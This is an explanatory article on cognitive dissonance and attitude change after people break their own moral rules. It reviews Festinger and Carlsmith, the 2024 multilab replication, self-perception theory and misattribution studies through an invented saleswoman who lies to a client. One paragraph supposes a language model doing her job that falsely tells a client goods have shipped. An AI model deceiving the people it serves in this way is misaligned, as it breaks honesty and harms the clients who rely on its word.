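# Dissonance reduction and attitude change after violating one's own principles

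## What is cognitive dissonance, and what does it predict after a broken principle?

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting cognitions, together with the motive to reduce the conflict. A cognition is anything people know or believe about the world, themselves or what they have done. The psychologist Leon Festinger introduced the theory in 1957, and social psychologists have since used it to explain why people who act against an opinion sometimes change that opinion. The same reasoning extends to moral rules. Someone who breaks one of their own rules may afterwards think less of the rule, and may then find it easier to break again.

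Suppose Nora, a saleswoman, thinks lying is wrong. A client asks whether his order has left the warehouse. It hasn't, but Nora tells him it went out this morning, and he is pleased enough to sign a second, larger order. Her lie is a violation, meaning an act against her own moral standard. The standard is her rule about what is right, and it includes how severely she judges other people who break it. Her attitude to lying is her evaluation of it, a slightly looser concept that researchers usually measure on a rating scale.

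### When two cognitions conflict

Festinger called two cognitions consonant if one follows from the other, dissonant if the opposite of one follows from the other when only those two are considered, and irrelevant if neither has any bearing on the other. "Follows" is much looser here than in logic and covers whatever a person has learned to expect. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Festinger (1962) gave the example of someone who stands unprotected in the rain and does not get wet.

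Nora believes that lying is wrong, so one would expect her to have told the client the truth. She knows she lied, so the two cognitions are dissonant. Her knowledge that the lie brought in an order is consonant with having told it, and her knowledge of the colour of the warehouse doors is irrelevant to it. A colleague who sees nothing wrong with lying to clients could tell the same lie and feel no dissonance.

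Festinger thought of dissonance as a motive that, like hunger, pushes a person to relieve it. But he noted that although people can nearly always find something to eat, they may struggle to find a way to reduce dissonance, so a good deal of it can persist for a long time.

Later psychologists narrowed the theory. Greenwald and Ronis (1978), in *Twenty Years of Cognitive Dissonance*, complained that the newer versions covered only cases where people feel responsible for what happened, and that the motive had come to look like a defence of self-esteem. Those versions no longer cover the man who stays dry in the rain, but they still cover Nora, because she chose to lie and would like to think of herself as honest.

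### How much dissonance, and what reduces it

Not every conflict matters equally. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, made the total depend on a simple ratio:

dissonance = D / (D + C)

D is the sum of the cognitions that are dissonant with the act, and C is the sum of those consonant with it, each weighted by its importance to the person. Irrelevant cognitions stay out of the sum. (Some summaries describe a ratio of dissonant to consonant cognitions, as Tueanrat and Alamanos (2026), in *Cognitive Dissonance Theory*, do. That is a different quantity with no upper limit, while Festinger's ratio cannot exceed 1.)

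These weights are invented to illustrate the ratio. If Nora's rule against lying has a weight of 6 and the new order has a weight of 2, her dissonance is 6 / (6 + 2), or 0.75.

Now suppose Nora's manager had told her to lie and threatened to fire her if she refused. The threat is a strong outside justification, consonant with the lie. If it has a weight of 10, the ratio becomes 6 / (6 + 12), or 0.33. Nora can still think lying is just as wrong as before, because the threat explains why she lied.

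Without the threat, she could get some relief by caring less about honesty. If the weight of the rule drops from 6 to 2, the ratio is 2 / (2 + 2), or 0.5. To reach 0.33 this way alone, she would have to cut the rule's weight to 1.

The theory's least obvious prediction is that the less outside reason people had for acting against a belief, the more they should change the belief afterwards, so smaller rewards should produce bigger changes of mind. Festinger and Carlsmith tested this by paying students either $1 or $20 to describe a dull task as fun. According to Festinger, the pressure to change is greatest when the reward or threat was only just enough to make the person act.

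People who keep to a rule can also change their attitudes afterwards. Festinger described an experiment by Elliot Aronson and Carlsmith, who left four-year-olds alone with an attractive toy and forbade them to play with it, under either a mild or a severe threat. None of the threatened children touched it. Those under the severe threat mostly liked the toy more afterwards, while those under the mild threat tended to like it less, as if they needed a reason of their own for having left it alone. By the same logic, if Nora had refused to lie, without much pressure to refuse, she might have come to think that the order wasn't worth having anyway.

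The ratio's weakness is that nobody can list all the cognitions that bear on an act, as Festinger admitted, or weigh them. Researchers therefore use it to predict the direction of attitude change. They change one term they can control, such as a payment, and see whether attitudes move the way the ratio implies.

### Why the attitude tends to move

Nora's dissonance is between what she did and what she believes, so in principle she could reduce it by changing either. The simplest remedy is to take back the lie, which she could still do in the first hour or so. But once the client has signed, told his own customers and arranged his week around the delivery, the lie has had its effects and she can't undo it. Festinger argued that when a person can no longer withdraw a statement, the main way left to reduce the dissonance is to change their private opinion.

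More generally, Festinger held that a cognition resists change mainly because it matches a reality the person can plainly see or because it fits with many other things the person believes. The dissonance between two cognitions can grow only as large as the resistance of the less resistant one. Beyond that point, that cognition changes. Nora's memory of what she said matches a plain fact, so her opinion of lying seems to be the less resistant of the two.

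Nora's rule against lying may be hard to change, though, because it fits with what she tells her children, why she trusts her friends and how she sees herself. A student's opinion of a dull task has almost no such connections to the rest of the student's life. Festinger's account therefore gives some reason to expect that people will protect a moral rule and reduce dissonance in other ways. A finding about opinions of dull tasks can't be applied to moral standards without further evidence.

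### The other ways out

Festinger listed three general ways to reduce dissonance: change one of the conflicting cognitions, add consonant ones, or make the conflict seem less important. Later researchers subdivided these and added more. The methods differ greatly in how they affect the broken principle.

| Way of reducing dissonance | What Nora might think or do | Effect on her rule against lying |
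|---|---|---|
| Change the attitude | Decide that lying to clients about dates is acceptable | Weakens it |
| Add a justification | Recall that the order will keep two colleagues in work | Leaves it standing, unless the justification would excuse almost any lie |
| Trivialise the act | Tell herself that it was only a day's delay | Leaves it standing |
| Trivialise the rule | Tell herself that honesty is overrated | Weakens it |
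| Deny responsibility | Blame the sales targets | Leaves it standing |
| Make amends | Confess to the client and offer a discount | Supports it |

*A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* (Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm, 2020) lists separately two kinds of trivialising that are easy to confuse, playing down the act and playing down the rule. Someone who plays down the act can still hold the rule as strongly as before, whereas playing down the rule reduces its importance to the person, as in the invented figures, where its weight fell from 6 to 2.

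Festinger never really settled which way of reducing dissonance people choose, and most later experiments measured little besides attitude change. In *Trivialization* (1995), Simon, Greenberg and Brehm found that when they drew participants' attention to the attitude they had held beforehand, the participants played down the conflict and kept the attitude. In another of their studies, participants used whichever option came first, trivialising or attitude change. This second result is a reason to be a little wary of the wider literature, because an experiment that gives people only a questionnaire about their attitude offers them only one way to reduce dissonance. Tueanrat and Alamanos note that few studies have looked at several ways at once, and say it is unclear whether people will change their behaviour when an easier option is available.

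Moral violations also bring guilt, which often leads people to repair what they did. Cancino-Montecinos and colleagues conjecture that someone who feels guilty will tend to change their behaviour to make up for the wrong, and will try harder if the people watching share the rule. *Why Does the “Sinner” Act Prosocially?* cites work that offers some support, in which people who recalled their own immoral acts became keener to help others, a response psychologists call moral cleansing. But guilt can also lead people to make excuses. Tueanrat and Alamanos report an experiment by Gosling, Denizeau and Oberlé in which denying responsibility reduced dissonance. The results suggested that denial may work better than trivialising, especially where people feel shame or guilt.

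So the theory predicts only that Nora will be under pressure to reduce the dissonance. Coming to approve of lying is one way she could do that.

### Three links from one lie to the next

The worry about broken principles is that violating one changes a person's attitude, that this change extends to their moral standard, and that the changed standard alters their later conduct. Each step needs its own evidence, because any of them could fail while the other two hold.

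Suppose Nora now tells a researcher that lying to clients isn't so bad. She may have thought so all along, which would help explain why she lied. To show that such an act changes attitudes, researchers need to compare people they led to perform it with similar people they didn't. In the usual design, called induced compliance, an experimenter leads people to act against an opinion they hold and then measures that opinion. Even when the result is clear, the cause is open to dispute, because rival theories explain the same change without any discomfort.

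People can soften their attitude to a single violation while keeping their moral standard. Nora could decide that this one lie to this one client was fine, and still be furious when a colleague does the same. Evidence that the standard itself has changed has to come from how people judge the rule in general, or how they judge others who break it.

Even if Nora loosens her rule, that may not change what she says to the next client. Mulder and van Dijk (2020), in *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior*, observe that after doing wrong, some people compensate and others go further. They also point to a problem with earlier research on excuses, which measured people's excuses and their worsening behaviour together. People inclined to misbehave may also be inclined to make excuses, so the excuses may not have caused the behaviour.

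A second lie would not prove the chain either. Nora may have learned only that lying brings in orders and that clients rarely check. Or she may lie again because a second lie makes the first look less out of character, which researchers call "act rationalisation". In a benign example from Tueanrat and Alamanos, smokers who had agreed to give up cigarettes for a short period tended to agree to a longer one afterwards. In both cases, a person can repeat the behaviour without changing their moral standard.

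The same questions can be asked about a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, though it works very differently from a person. A language model produces text piece by piece. It calculates how likely each possible next piece is, given the text so far, then the software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. The text available to the model at that moment is its context window, which holds its instructions, the user's messages and its own earlier outputs. If a model doing Nora's job has falsely told a client that the goods have shipped, that sentence is part of the context for the next one. For a model, a violation is an act against the rules that its developers trained it to follow or that its instructions contain. During training, developers set the numbers that turn a context into predictions by adjusting them over a vast number of examples. These numbers stay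 fixed while the model talks to the client, and only more training can make a lasting change to them. The false sentence can affect the rest of that conversation, but it can affect another only if someone copies the text into a new context window or trains the model on it.

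## Do people change an attitude after acting against it?

The best-known test of whether people change an attitude after acting against it is Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment with payments of $1 and $20. The psychologist Herbert Kelman had tried something similar in 1953. He offered people rewards for making a statement they disagreed with and expected larger rewards to change more opinions, but smaller rewards changed more. However, some participants never made the statement, and more people made it when the reward was larger, so the groups he compared may have held different opinions from the start. Festinger and Carlsmith therefore needed a lie that nearly everyone would tell for either amount.

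### One dollar or twenty

Seventy-one male students from an introductory psychology course at Stanford took part. Each student spent half an hour using one hand to put 12 spools on a tray, empty it and fill it again. He then spent another half hour turning 48 square pegs, a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter sat by with a stopwatch and took notes as if this were the whole experiment, but the tasks were only meant to give every student the same rather dull experience.

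The experimenter then told each student a false story. He said he was comparing people who came to the tasks with no expectations, like this student, with people who had first heard from an assistant that the tasks were fun. Students in the control group heard nothing more. With the others, the experimenter became hesitant and a little embarrassed, and said the assistant couldn't come that day. He asked the student to take the assistant's place and be on call in future, for $1 in one group and $20 in the other.

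Students who agreed told a young woman, supposedly the next participant, that the tasks were enjoyable. She was working for the experimenters, and she replied that a friend had found the experiment boring and had advised her to get out of it. Most of the students assured her that it was very interesting.

Finally, every student saw an interviewer who seemed to be collecting opinions for the psychology department and who didn't know which group the student was in. The interviewer asked the student to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely interesting).

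Under the theory's ratio, $20 is a much stronger reason for the lie than $1, so the students paid $1 should have had more dissonance. The easiest way to reduce it was to view the spool and peg tasks more favorably. The experimenter encouraged this by telling every student, including those in the control group, that most people found the tasks quite interesting.

| Group (20 students each) | Enjoyment of the tasks (−5 to +5) | Wish to take part in a similar experiment (−5 to +5) |
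|---|---|---|
| Control, no lie | −0.45 | −0.62 |
| Lied for $1 | +1.35 | +1.20 |
| Lied for $20 | −0.05 | −0.25 |

The $1 group rated the tasks as more enjoyable than the control group (p = .02) and the $20 group (p = .03) did. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ, and psychologists usually require one below .05. The gaps in the second column are about as big, but the answers varied more and neither comparison with the $1 group had a p-value below .05. The groups hardly differed when the interviewer asked how much they had learned about their own abilities, which had nothing to do with the lie, so the $1 students hadn't simply become more positive about everything.

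The $1 students might have changed their attitude more because they worked harder at the lie and talked themselves into it. Festinger and Carlsmith had secretly taped the conversations to check. Two raters who didn't know how much each student was paid scored how strongly the students praised the tasks, how convincing they were and how long they stayed on the subject. The $20 students scored slightly higher on every measure, so extra effort doesn't explain why the $1 students changed more.

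A harder problem is that Festinger and Carlsmith left out 11 students. Five suspected the real purpose, three refused the job, two told the woman that someone had hired them to say it was fun, and one demanded her phone number so that he could call and explain. Seven of the 11 came from the $1 group, which shrank from 27 to 20, while the $20 group shrank from 24 to 20. The students who resisted lying may well have had the firmest opinions, and leaving them out would make a group's opinions look easier to change. The difference in exclusions is only three people, but the groups are small. The reported statistics imply a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations between the $1 and $20 groups, with a plausible range from just above zero to about 1.3.

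### From payment to choice

Researchers soon moved away from payments, partly because rival explanations of the results kept appearing. In the newer version, all participants act against their attitude in the same way, usually by writing a short essay supporting a policy they dislike. The experimenter reminds some of them that they are free to refuse (high choice) and tells the others to write (low choice). *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) traces this version to a 1967 paper by Linder, Cooper and Jones.

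Being free to refuse, like being paid little, leaves people with less excuse for writing the essay. People who were ordered to write it can blame the order, much as Nora could blame her manager's threat for her lie. Dissonance theory therefore predicts more attitude change under high choice.

Spending five minutes thinking up arguments for a policy may make people like it a little more, even without dissonance. The method also had the advantage of controlling for this, since the high-choice and low-choice groups think up the same kind of arguments and should be affected about equally. It seemed that only dissonance would produce a difference between the groups' attitudes, so psychologists came to treat that difference as the usual sign that dissonance had occurred.

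People ordered to write an essay they disagree with are an imperfect control group, because they may still feel dissonance before settling on the order as an excuse. Critics had been asking since the 1960s for an additional control group whose members did nothing inconsistent with their attitudes.

Croyle and Cooper (1983) did include such a group. They asked 30 students who opposed banning alcohol on campus to write about a ban, with ten students in each group. Those who wrote in favour of it under high choice changed their attitude more than those who did so under low choice, and more than those who argued for their own side. Vaidis and colleagues put the effect at d = 2.40, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. An average effect in social psychology is around 0.4, and the averages in two reviews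 of induced-compliance experiments were 0.81 and 0.51, so an effect of 2.40 from groups of ten is hard to accept as accurate.

### The test in 39 laboratories

Vaidis and colleagues modeled a much larger experiment on Croyle and Cooper's. It was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the design, measures and main analyses before data collection, which left little room to adjust the analysis until it showed an effect. The team recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries, and some of the laboratories had long experience with dissonance experiments.

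In all but two laboratories, students gave their opinion of various university policies at least a week before the session. At the session, they read that a committee was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees. (Two laboratories used other unpopular ideas, harder exams and classes at 6 a.m.) The committee supposedly had enough arguments against the rise and wanted only arguments in favour, which it would read before making its recommendation.

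The researchers randomly assigned students to three conditions. In the high-choice condition, the experimenter reminded students that the task was voluntary and asked whether they were willing, and they signed a form confirming that they understood. In the low-choice condition, the experimenter told them to begin. Students in the neutral condition were as free to refuse as the high-choice group but wrote about other topics that future committees might look into. Croyle and Cooper had instead used essays supporting the writer's own side as the comparison, which may strengthen an attitude and so exaggerate the contrast.

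Everyone had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs, then rated the fee rise from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). Vaidis and colleagues excluded some participants, including students who had guessed the study's purpose or didn't expect to be at the same university the next year. They also dropped one laboratory that had lost too many participants. That left 3,822 people for the main comparison, 2,724 of whom had also given their opinion beforehand.

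| Average rating | For the fee rise, high choice | For the fee rise, low choice | Neutral essay, high choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Attitude before | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Attitude after | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change, among those rated twice | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |

The reminder made high-choice students feel much freer to decline than low-choice students did (d = 0.77, 95% interval 0.69 to 0.84), but it made no detectable difference to their attitudes. After the essay, the two groups' attitudes differed by d = −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04), slightly opposite to the predicted direction. The difference in how far students' attitudes had moved was d = 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.11). Vaidis and colleagues had planned for an effect of only 0.20, and both intervals exclude even that, so being free to refuse has at most a very small effect in this set-up.

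Writing the essay did shift attitudes. High-choice students who had argued for the fee rise were more favourable to it afterwards than those who had written the neutral essay, by d = 0.26 (0.18 to 0.34), and comparing individual changes in attitude gave d = 0.31 (0.22 to 0.41). The difference is about half a point on a nine-point scale. The neutral group also moved up by almost half a point without arguing for higher fees, perhaps because their ratings started so near the bottom of the scale that they had little room to fall. The students who had argued for the fee rise still strongly opposed it afterwards, though a little less than before.

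Earlier researchers routinely excluded participants who ignored the instructions and argued for their own side, sometimes about a fifth of a group. These participants probably had the strongest views. Vaidis and colleagues kept them in the main analysis and excluded them from a second one. They excluded 11% of the high-choice essay writers and 6% of the low-choice ones, so the usual practice would have tilted the comparison towards the expected result. Even with these exclusions, the difference between high and low choice was only d = 0.015.

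Vaidis and colleagues varied choice rather than money, so their results don't directly test the effect of payment, but they do undermine the method that most later researchers relied on.

### Did the choice manipulation fail?

Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones, both longtime dissonance researchers, published a commentary defending the older findings. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues reply for the replication team in *When Replication Fails* (2024).

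The most serious objection comes from Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones, who argue that students in the low-choice group felt free enough to experience dissonance, and so changed their attitudes as well. These students rated their freedom to decline at 4.44 on average, close to the middle of the scale and higher than in most earlier studies. This explanation would fit the results, since the two groups' attitudes changed by the same amount.

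Sleegers and colleagues collected 61 studies that had reported felt choice and found nine in which low-choice participants had felt freer still. The original researchers had interpreted all nine as supporting dissonance theory. This answer is weaker than it looks, because it relies on the same small, older studies that Sleegers and colleagues distrust elsewhere. Their other answer, that nobody has established how much freedom a person needs to feel before dissonance sets in, seems better. If attitude change rises steadily with felt freedom, a two-point difference in felt freedom should have produced at least some difference in attitude. The objection works only if there is a threshold and both groups were already past it, and dissonance researchers have never agreed that a threshold exists.

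In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) tried to defend the role of choice using the same data. They looked at how free each student reported feeling, rather than what the experimenter had said. Among students who wrote for the fee rise, only those who reported high freedom brought their attitude into line with the essay. They take this as support for the original theory. They also suspect that modern consent procedures, and years of clicking "accept" on websites, have changed how participants understand being told that they have a choice.

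Their reanalysis loses the main advantage of an experiment, random assignment, so students who felt free may have differed from the others in many ways. As Sleegers and colleagues point out, someone who strongly opposes higher fees may both feel less free while defending them and be less likely to change their mind. In the neutral group, students who felt freer ended up less favourable to the fee rise, which dissonance theory does not obviously explain. Students also rated their freedom after giving their attitude, so those who had come to favour the fee rise may have looked back on the essay as more voluntary.

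Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones suggest, among other possibilities, that because the experiment took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, students may have blamed their discomfort on masks and distancing and so had less reason to change their attitude. Sleegers and colleagues reply that this should also have eliminated the effect of the essay, which still appeared. But their reply assumes that dissonance caused that effect. If the students had persuaded themselves with their own arguments, blaming their discomfort on masks and distancing would not have changed it.

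Another suggestion is that the short unrelated task at the start made the fee question seem less important. The reply to this is more convincing. People have nearly always been doing something else just before they act against their beliefs, so if a few minutes of an unrelated task removes the effect, the effect can't happen very often in ordinary life.

Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones also appeal to the number of earlier experiments. Sleegers and colleagues gathered 104 studies that used essays and varied choice. Apart from their own, these studies averaged about 17 people per group, and the largest average in any study was 70. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology requires about 86 people per group. None of the earlier studies was preregistered. A literature like this can contain many positive results without being strong evidence, because results from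 small studies vary widely and those without positive results tend to stay unpublished.

The choice effect could still exist in some cultures and not in others. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* is a registered plan to test for this in the replication data, which cover 18 countries after exclusions. Self-construal is how people define themselves, for instance as separate individuals or through their ties to others. The hypotheses are that the effect will be stronger among people who see themselves as more independent, in more individualistic countries, and in countries where an independent view of the self is more common. The plan does not yet report results.

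### Evidence from free choices

Besides essay studies, dissonance theory draws on the free-choice method, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. People rank a set of items such as art prints, choose between two of them, and then rank the whole set again. The chosen item tends to rise and the rejected one to fall, and for decades psychologists took this "spreading" as evidence that choosing had changed people's preferences. Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that the usual analysis can produce spreading even when no preference has changed. Suppose Jane and John each rank one print seventh and another ninth. Jane then chooses the seventh and John the ninth. A ranking is only a rough measure of what someone likes, and John's choice suggests that he liked the ninth print more than his ranking showed. He will probably rank it higher the next time, even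 if choosing it didn't change his preferences. Researchers either counted such movement as spreading or dropped people like John and kept people like Jane, and both practices bias the average towards spreading. Chen and Risen confirmed this by having people complete both rankings before they chose. They still found spreading, which the choice could not have caused. Choices may still change preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, point to an experiment by Sharot and others in which participants' preferences shifted even though they only believed they had chosen and the experimenter had fixed the outcome beforehand. But we can't tell from the older free-choice studies how much of the spreading reflected a real change in preferences.

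### What moved the essay writers?

The most solid finding in the replication is that people who argued for the fee rise became slightly more favourable to it, an effect that did not vary significantly between laboratories. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers says this finding "tends to support the core hypothesis" of the theory. Festinger's original version was about inconsistency, after all, and the emphasis on choice came later.

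The trouble is that the two essays differed in more than one way. Students who wrote for the fee rise acted against their opinion, but they also spent up to five minutes looking for good reasons to raise fees, which the neutral group had no cause to do. They may simply have found some. (They may also have inferred their attitude from what they had just written, as rival theories suggest.)

Evidence for this kind of self-persuasion dates from the 1950s, when Janis and King found that people who improvised a speech for a view they rejected moved further towards it than people who read out a prepared one. Both groups had said something they didn't believe, but only the improvisers had to come up with the content. Festinger and Carlsmith thought the evidence for self-persuasion inconclusive, and their tapes counted against it in their own experiment. But the students on the tapes had all told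 the same lie, so the tapes can't explain why people who argue for a policy end up liking it more than people who write about something else.

Vaidis and colleagues looked for signs of discomfort, which dissonance theory requires but self-persuasion does not. Students in the high-choice condition who wrote in favor of the fee rise reported feeling somewhat more uncomfortable (d = 0.22) and clearly more conflicted (d = 0.58) than the neutral group. Those who wrote in favor of it in the low-choice condition felt much the same as the high-choice group.

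The discomfort students felt while writing may not have caused the change, however. If it had, the most uncomfortable students would be expected to change most. But in the high-choice essay group, students who reported more discomfort or conflict were less favourable to the fee rise afterwards. And when Vaidis and colleagues adjusted statistically for these feelings, the gap between the essay group and the neutral group grew rather than shrinking, as dissonance theory would suggest it should.

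This doesn't rule out dissonance. The students described their feelings only after giving their attitude, and those who had already changed their minds may have felt better by then and remembered the writing as less unpleasant. Students who were firmly against the rise would also tend to be more uncomfortable and less favourable, whatever happened in the others. To separate the explanations, researchers would need a comparison group that thinks through the same arguments without acting against its own view, and the neutral essay doesn't provide one.

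How likely Nora is to change her attitude depends heavily on which explanation is right. A student who argues for higher fees has to think of reasons for them. When Nora told a client that his order had left the warehouse, she didn't need to think of any reason why lying is acceptable. If the essay effect comes from the arguments, it gives little reason to expect her opinion of lying to soften, unless she later starts making excuses for what she said.

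## Why would an act change the attitude behind it?

Most psychological theories explain the attitude change without relying on self-persuasion. In nearly all of them, the act makes the person feel bad and changing the attitude brings relief, although psychologists disagree about what causes the bad feeling. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory doesn't involve a bad feeling.

Suppose Nora promises to hold the last pallet of a tile for a client until Monday. On Friday another customer offers slightly more, and she sells it. A month later, she thinks promises to clients matter less than she used to believe. The theories differ on why her attitude changed and what would have prevented the change.

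### Discomfort or inference?

In Festinger's theory, Nora cares less about her rule because that relieves her discomfort over the sale. If she blames the discomfort on a bad night's sleep, she has no reason to care less about the rule.

Bem, who developed his theory between 1965 and 1972, thought people could arrive at the same attitude without any discomfort. He proposed that they infer their attitudes partly from what they have done and the circumstances in which they did it. When their inner feelings are weak or unclear, they are in much the same position as an onlooker. Sivacek (1978), in *A Critical Appraisal of Self-Perception Theory*, gives the example of a man who concludes from always eating brown bread that he likes it, just as his wife would.

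Bem got the idea from the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. Adults can teach a child the word "blue" by pointing at blue things, but they can't point at the child's feelings. They have to guess the feelings from what the child does, and the child learns to guess them the same way. Bem allowed for exceptions, such as a pain bad enough to make the child cry, but he thought people overestimate how directly they know their own minds.

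On this account, Nora sees that she sold the pallet for a small gain when nobody was making her do it, and concludes that promises to clients can't matter that much to her. If her manager had ordered the sale, the order would explain it, and she would learn little about herself. Dissonance theory also predicts more change when there is less outside pressure, so experiments that vary only payment or choice can't easily distinguish the two accounts.

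For his main evidence, Bem described Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment to observers and asked them to estimate how much a student in it had enjoyed the tasks. They thought a student paid $1 had enjoyed the tasks more than a student paid $20, which was the pattern in the real students' ratings. The observers had not told the lie themselves, so they had no dissonance to reduce. Bem argued that they found the $1 student more believable, since someone who praises a task for a dollar probably means it, and that the real students had reasoned about themselves in the same way.

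This shows that inference could produce the pattern, but a different process may have produced it in the real students. The observers may not have reasoned as Bem supposed either. Sivacek suspected that they took a large payment as a hint that the experimenter was asking for something distasteful. When chance decided the payment, so that its size was no longer a hint, the effect shrank greatly. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) found that the results of such simulations also depend on whether observers focus on the person or the situation.

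Unlike the observers, the students had sat through the dull hour themselves, and Nora presumably remembers caring about promises. Bem answered that new behaviour updates an attitude, and that people can neither recall the old one nor notice the change. By 1972 he had accepted that inner feelings matter somewhat, but he didn't specify how strong they must be to override the inference. Sivacek objects that this makes the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can always blame a failed prediction on unexpected inner feelings. He also cites a 1975 report by Taylor that people infer attitudes from their behaviour only when the issue is unimportant to them. If that is generally true, self-perception probably explains opinions of a peg-turning task better than it explains changes in moral rules.

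### Blaming a pill

Only dissonance theory attributes the attitude change to a bad feeling, so one way to test it is to give people something else to blame the feeling on. Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper took this idea from Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer, who held that bodily arousal is ambiguous and that people interpret it by looking for a likely cause around them. A student who thinks a pill has made him tense has no reason to change his opinion to feel better.

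Zanna and Cooper (1974), in *Dissonance and the pill*, tested 77 male first-year students. According to Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's *Misattribution of Arousal and Cognitive Dissonance*, each student thought he was in a memory study, tried to memorise 12 nonsense words, and swallowed a capsule that contained only powdered milk. On the consent form, some students read that the capsule might make them tense, some that it might relax them, and some that it had no side effects.

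While the students waited for the supposed drug to be absorbed, the experimenter introduced a separate study of opinions. He gave some students a lot of choice about taking part and others little. They all had ten minutes to write the most forceful essay they could in favour of banning inflammatory speakers from campus. Each student then rated, on 31-point scales, how tense he felt, what he thought of the ban and how free he had felt to decline.

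| What students expected from the pill | What they could blame for feeling tense | Effect of high choice on attitude |
|---|---|---|
| No side effects | The essay | More change towards the ban than under low choice |
| Tension | The pill | Almost none |
| Relaxation | The essay, since the pill should have calmed them | Larger than with no side effects |

Self-perception theory has trouble explaining this. Students in all three groups wrote the same kind of essay under the same conditions, so an onlooker would have inferred about the same attitude in each group. If anything, a student who blamed the pill for his tension had less reason to think he disliked what he was writing, so he should have inferred that he agreed with it more.

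The tension ratings fit the theory less well. High choice made students report more tension only when they expected no side effects. Those who expected to relax reported feeling calmer than the others, yet under high choice they changed their attitudes the most. They may have felt tense despite the pill, decided that the essay must really have upset them, and still given the rating that the consent form had led them to expect. If so, the scale missed the feeling that the theory relies on. The groups were also small, with at most about 13 students each, and the experiment tested how expectations about the pill altered a choice effect that the much larger 2024 replication failed to find.

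In 1978 Cooper, Zanna and Taves tested the same idea with real drugs, in an experiment summarised in *Dissonance Arousal* (Croyle and Cooper, 1983). All the students thought they had taken a placebo, but some had taken an amphetamine and others a sedative. Under high choice, the amphetamine increased attitude change and the sedative reduced it. Students who had taken the amphetamine changed their attitudes even under low choice, as if they had mistaken the drug's effects for discomfort about the essay. An amphetamine might also help people write a livelier essay and so persuade themselves, but this couldn't explain the 1974 results, because nobody in that experiment took a real drug.

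Croyle and Cooper looked for signs of this arousal by repeating their alcohol-ban experiment, which had found a large attitude change, with another 30 students. They used electrodes to record brief rises in how well the students' skin conducted electricity, a common sign of arousal. After a statistical adjustment, students who freely argued against their own view averaged 8.1 of these rises, compared with 5.5 for those who had to argue against it and 4.6 for those who freely argued for it.

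But this time the aroused students didn't change their attitudes. Croyle and Cooper suggest that they blamed their arousal on the electrodes, just as the earlier students had blamed the pill. This is a reasonable guess, but arousal without attitude change is also what one would expect if the two were unrelated.

Losch and Cacioppo (1990), in *Cognitive dissonance may enhance sympathetic tonus*, addressed a different criticism, that people associate pills with unpleasant experiences, which could affect how they interpret their feelings. They therefore gave participants something other than a pill to blame for their feelings. They concluded that people change their attitudes to get rid of a bad feeling, not because of arousal alone.

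### Small departures and large ones

Both theories could be right about different acts. Most people prefer one position on an issue but find others near it acceptable, a range psychologists call the latitude of acceptance. The positions they object to make up the latitude of rejection. Someone who wants tuition fees frozen might accept a 1% rise but strongly oppose a 10% one.

Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977), in *Dissonance and self-perception*, proposed that people who argue for a position they find acceptable infer their attitude from what they have said, as in Bem's theory, while those who argue for a position they reject experience dissonance. To test this, they had participants endorse either an acceptable position or one they rejected, and gave some of them an outside stimulus to blame for any tension. If discomfort drives attitude change, blaming the stimulus should prevent that change.

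When a position fell in participants' latitude of rejection, meaning they found it unacceptable, those who could blame the stimulus for their discomfort changed their attitudes no more than low-choice participants. When the position fell in their latitude of acceptance, meaning they found it acceptable, participants who could blame the stimulus still changed their attitudes more than the low-choice group, so discomfort doesn't seem to have caused that change.

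David Ronis and Anthony Greenwald challenged this division of labour two years later. In *On the relationship of data to theory*, Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1979) replied that neither theory alone could explain all the results. That may be so, but a combination of two theories will nearly always fit more results than either one. The combination makes a firm prediction only if researchers determine each person's limits before the experiment.

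If the division is right, minor breaches of a rule may affect a person's attitude to it differently from serious ones. Nora may think it acceptable to deliver a day later than she promised. Each time she does it, she could come to see herself as a little more relaxed about promises, without feeling uncomfortable. The experiment didn't test repeated acts, though, and it concerned opinions, not moral rules.

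### From inconsistency to the self

While dissonance researchers argued with Bem, they were also changing their own theory. Festinger had originally applied it to almost any inconsistency, including cases where nobody had done anything wrong. One of his examples was a person who believes both that people will soon reach the moon and that nobody can build a craft able to leave the atmosphere. He even used the theory to explain why, after a 1934 earthquake in India, people who had felt the shock but suffered no damage spread rumours of terrible disasters to come. Festinger thought the rumours reduced their dissonance.

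Greenwald and Ronis used the standard essay experiment to illustrate how dissonance theory had changed by 1978. In the original theory, the conflict is between "I believe X" and "I agreed to argue against X", while in later versions it is between "I caused something bad" and "I am a good person who doesn't do such things". They thought the later versions closely resembled theories of ego defence from the 1940s. They also wondered whether the original theory had ever been proved wrong. Inconsistency by itself might have a real but weaker effect, which the experiments had missed because threats to self-esteem are easier to detect.

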